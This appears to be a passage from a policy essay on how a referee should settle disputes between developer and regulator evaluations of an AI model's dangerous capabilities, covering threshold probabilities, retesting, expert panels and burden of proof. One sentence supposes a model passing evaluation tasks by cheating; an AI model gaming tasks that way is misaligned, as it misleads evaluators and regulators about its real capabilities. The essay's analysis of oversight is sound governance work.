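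Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can complete more than 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. The developer's evaluators report 20%, and the regulator's evaluators report 60%. A referee who averages the two figures would get 40% and allow the release.

But if one team is right and the other has made a mistake, the true figure is 20% or 60%, and 40% is certainly wrong. The referee needs to know how likely it is that the model exceeds the threshold. Call this probability p. If she restricts the model, the average cost of being wrong is:

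(1 − p) × cost of wrongful restriction

If she allows the release, it is:

p × cost of wrongful release

She should therefore restrict the model when:

p > cost of wrongful restriction / (cost of wrongful restriction + cost of wrongful release)

If a wrongful release would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, the cut-off for p is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. A referee who finds the two teams equally believable has a p of 50% and should restrict the model, whereas using the midpoint led to its release.

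The next table shows how the right decision depends on what the referee believes. The midpoint of the two estimates is 40% in every row.

| Referee's belief | p | Decision if wrongful release is nine times as costly | Decision if both errors are equally costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's team is right, with 60% probability | 60% | Restrict | Restrict |
| The developer's team is right, with 80% probability | 20% | Restrict | Release |
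| The true figure is about 40%, give or take 10 points | 16% | Restrict | Release |
| The true figure is about 40%, give or take 5 points | 2% | Release | Release |

The last two rows use a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 or 5 points. They apply to a referee who thinks both teams erred by similar amounts in opposite directions. In that case the midpoint is a good estimate of the score, but she can't decide what to do from the midpoint alone, because she also needs to know how uncertain it is.

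Using the midpoint can also be too restrictive. If the estimates were 45% and 65%, the midpoint would be 55%, which is above the threshold. But if the referee thought the lower estimate was right with 70% probability, p would be only 30%, and she should allow the release if the two errors were equally bad.

A referee who ignores the harm each error could do still makes an implicit choice about it, since requiring p to exceed 50% treats a wrongful restriction and a wrongful release as equally bad. The harm is hard to predict. A wrongful restriction might delay useful medical research, and a wrongful release might lead to nothing or to a disaster. Lawmakers could set the cut-off in advance, so that an evaluator or judge doesn't have to decide how much risk the public should accept.

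They would have to avoid adding a safety margin to both the threshold and the cut-off for p. If they had chosen a threshold of 50% because real danger begins at about 70%, wrongly releasing a model that scores 55% would do little harm, so the cut-off for p should be higher than if danger began at 50%.

### Running the test again

A referee in an AI dispute can usually have evaluators repeat a test, if the developer has kept the model version in question. Barbier could not do the same, because the Macondo blowout could not be repeated to measure how much oil came out. The closest court case is probably the dispute over the school and the earthquake fault, in which the judge reopened the case so that an expert could have the ground tested.

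Repeating a test often costs little compared with a wrong decision. Suppose that withholding a safe model for a year would cost $1 billion, and that a repeat test, using a set-up both sides accept, would take two weeks. The delay would cost at most about $38 million. If p is 50%, restricting the model for a year without retesting would cost an average of $500 million in lost benefits. The repeat test is well worth the delay if it is likely to settle the question.

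An agreed test will settle large differences more easily than small ones. With 100 independent tasks, the margin of error for a score near 50% is about 10 points either way at the 95% confidence level, so chance can't explain the gap between scores of 20% and 60%. But if the model scores 52%, the referee still can't be confident that it exceeds a 50% threshold. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 tasks.

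The two sides must also agree on what the threshold means. If a model completes 20% of the tasks with simple software and 60% with better software, the two teams may disagree without either having made a mistake. They would then be disputing which set-up the law refers to, and more testing can't settle that. Garlock's dispute was similar, because one side estimated what the company would have paid in settlements and the other what it would have owed after trials. If the law is meant to cover what a capable attacker could do, the referee should normally accept the higher score, unless the evaluators gave the model help that an attacker wouldn't have.

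The developer's control over access is a bigger obstacle. BP also held much of the data in its case, but it couldn't change the well afterward. A developer can update a model, withdraw the old version or limit what evaluators may try. The Commission's access powers address part of this problem in Europe. A rule could also require developers to keep an unchanged copy of any model under dispute.

### Which court procedures fit

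Joint statements seem especially well suited to AI. The two teams could list every difference between their set-ups and then test how much each one matters. If the teams differ on all six parts of the set-up, from the model version to the scoring rule, testing every combination would take 64 runs. But they could start from the developer's set-up and change one part at a time to match the regulator's, keeping each change as they go. That would take only five new runs, because they already have results for the two original set-ups.

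The order of the changes can affect the result. A larger computing budget might add little with simple software and a lot with better software, so the teams should try more than one order if they have time. Even so, the referee would learn which differences matter. If most of the gap came from the scoring rule, she could decide how evaluators should count tasks the model passed by cheating under the law, and might not need to judge which team was more skilled.

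Neutral experts could run the agreed test, but whoever chooses them would have a lot of influence, since American judges who appointed experts nearly always decided consistently with the experts' advice. The EU's scientific panel is meant to be independent of AI companies, but it is less clearly independent of the Commission, which appoints the experts for each evaluation and may be the developer's opponent in the same case. Both sides would find a panel more convincing if a separate administrator chose it, as in Kalkar and colleagues' plan.

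Random assignment is a simple way to reduce everyone's influence over that choice. The administrator could draw a name from a list of evaluators who had passed checks on skill, security and conflicts of interest. The list would be short for specialized subjects such as biological weapons, so a company might easily guess which evaluator it would get. Random repeat tests would still help, as they did in Gujarat. An evaluator who knew that another team might rerun a fifth of the tests would have a strong reason to report honestly.

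A final-offer rule, under which the referee picks the score closer to her own estimate, would be nearly useless. The developer cares only about keeping the official score at or below 50%, and the regulator only about getting it above 50%. The developer will therefore offer 50%, because a lower offer would be chosen less often and would gain the developer nothing if chosen. The regulator will offer 50.1% for the same reason. The referee's choice then depends entirely on whether her own estimate is above or below 50%. She has learned nothing from the parties, and the rule does not account for the harm each kind of error would do. Final offers might work better if the two sides proposed safeguards instead of scores, because safeguards can be more or less strict.

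The burden of proof matters most when the evidence stays unclear. Economic models of disputes suggest placing it on the better-informed side, which is usually the developer. With a cut-off of 10%, a developer would have to show at least a 90% probability that an AI model was at or below the threshold before releasing it, which is much stricter than the ordinary civil standard.

The burden also discourages developers from hiding information. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding it. The second rule is fairer when information is missing for innocent reasons, but it protects the public only if that finding blocks the model's release.

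A developer can't prove that no set-up would push its model over the threshold, so a law that puts the burden of proof on the developer should state how much testing is enough, for example by naming the tools, computing budget and number of attempts. Otherwise officials could keep any model off the market indefinitely by repeatedly asking for one more test.
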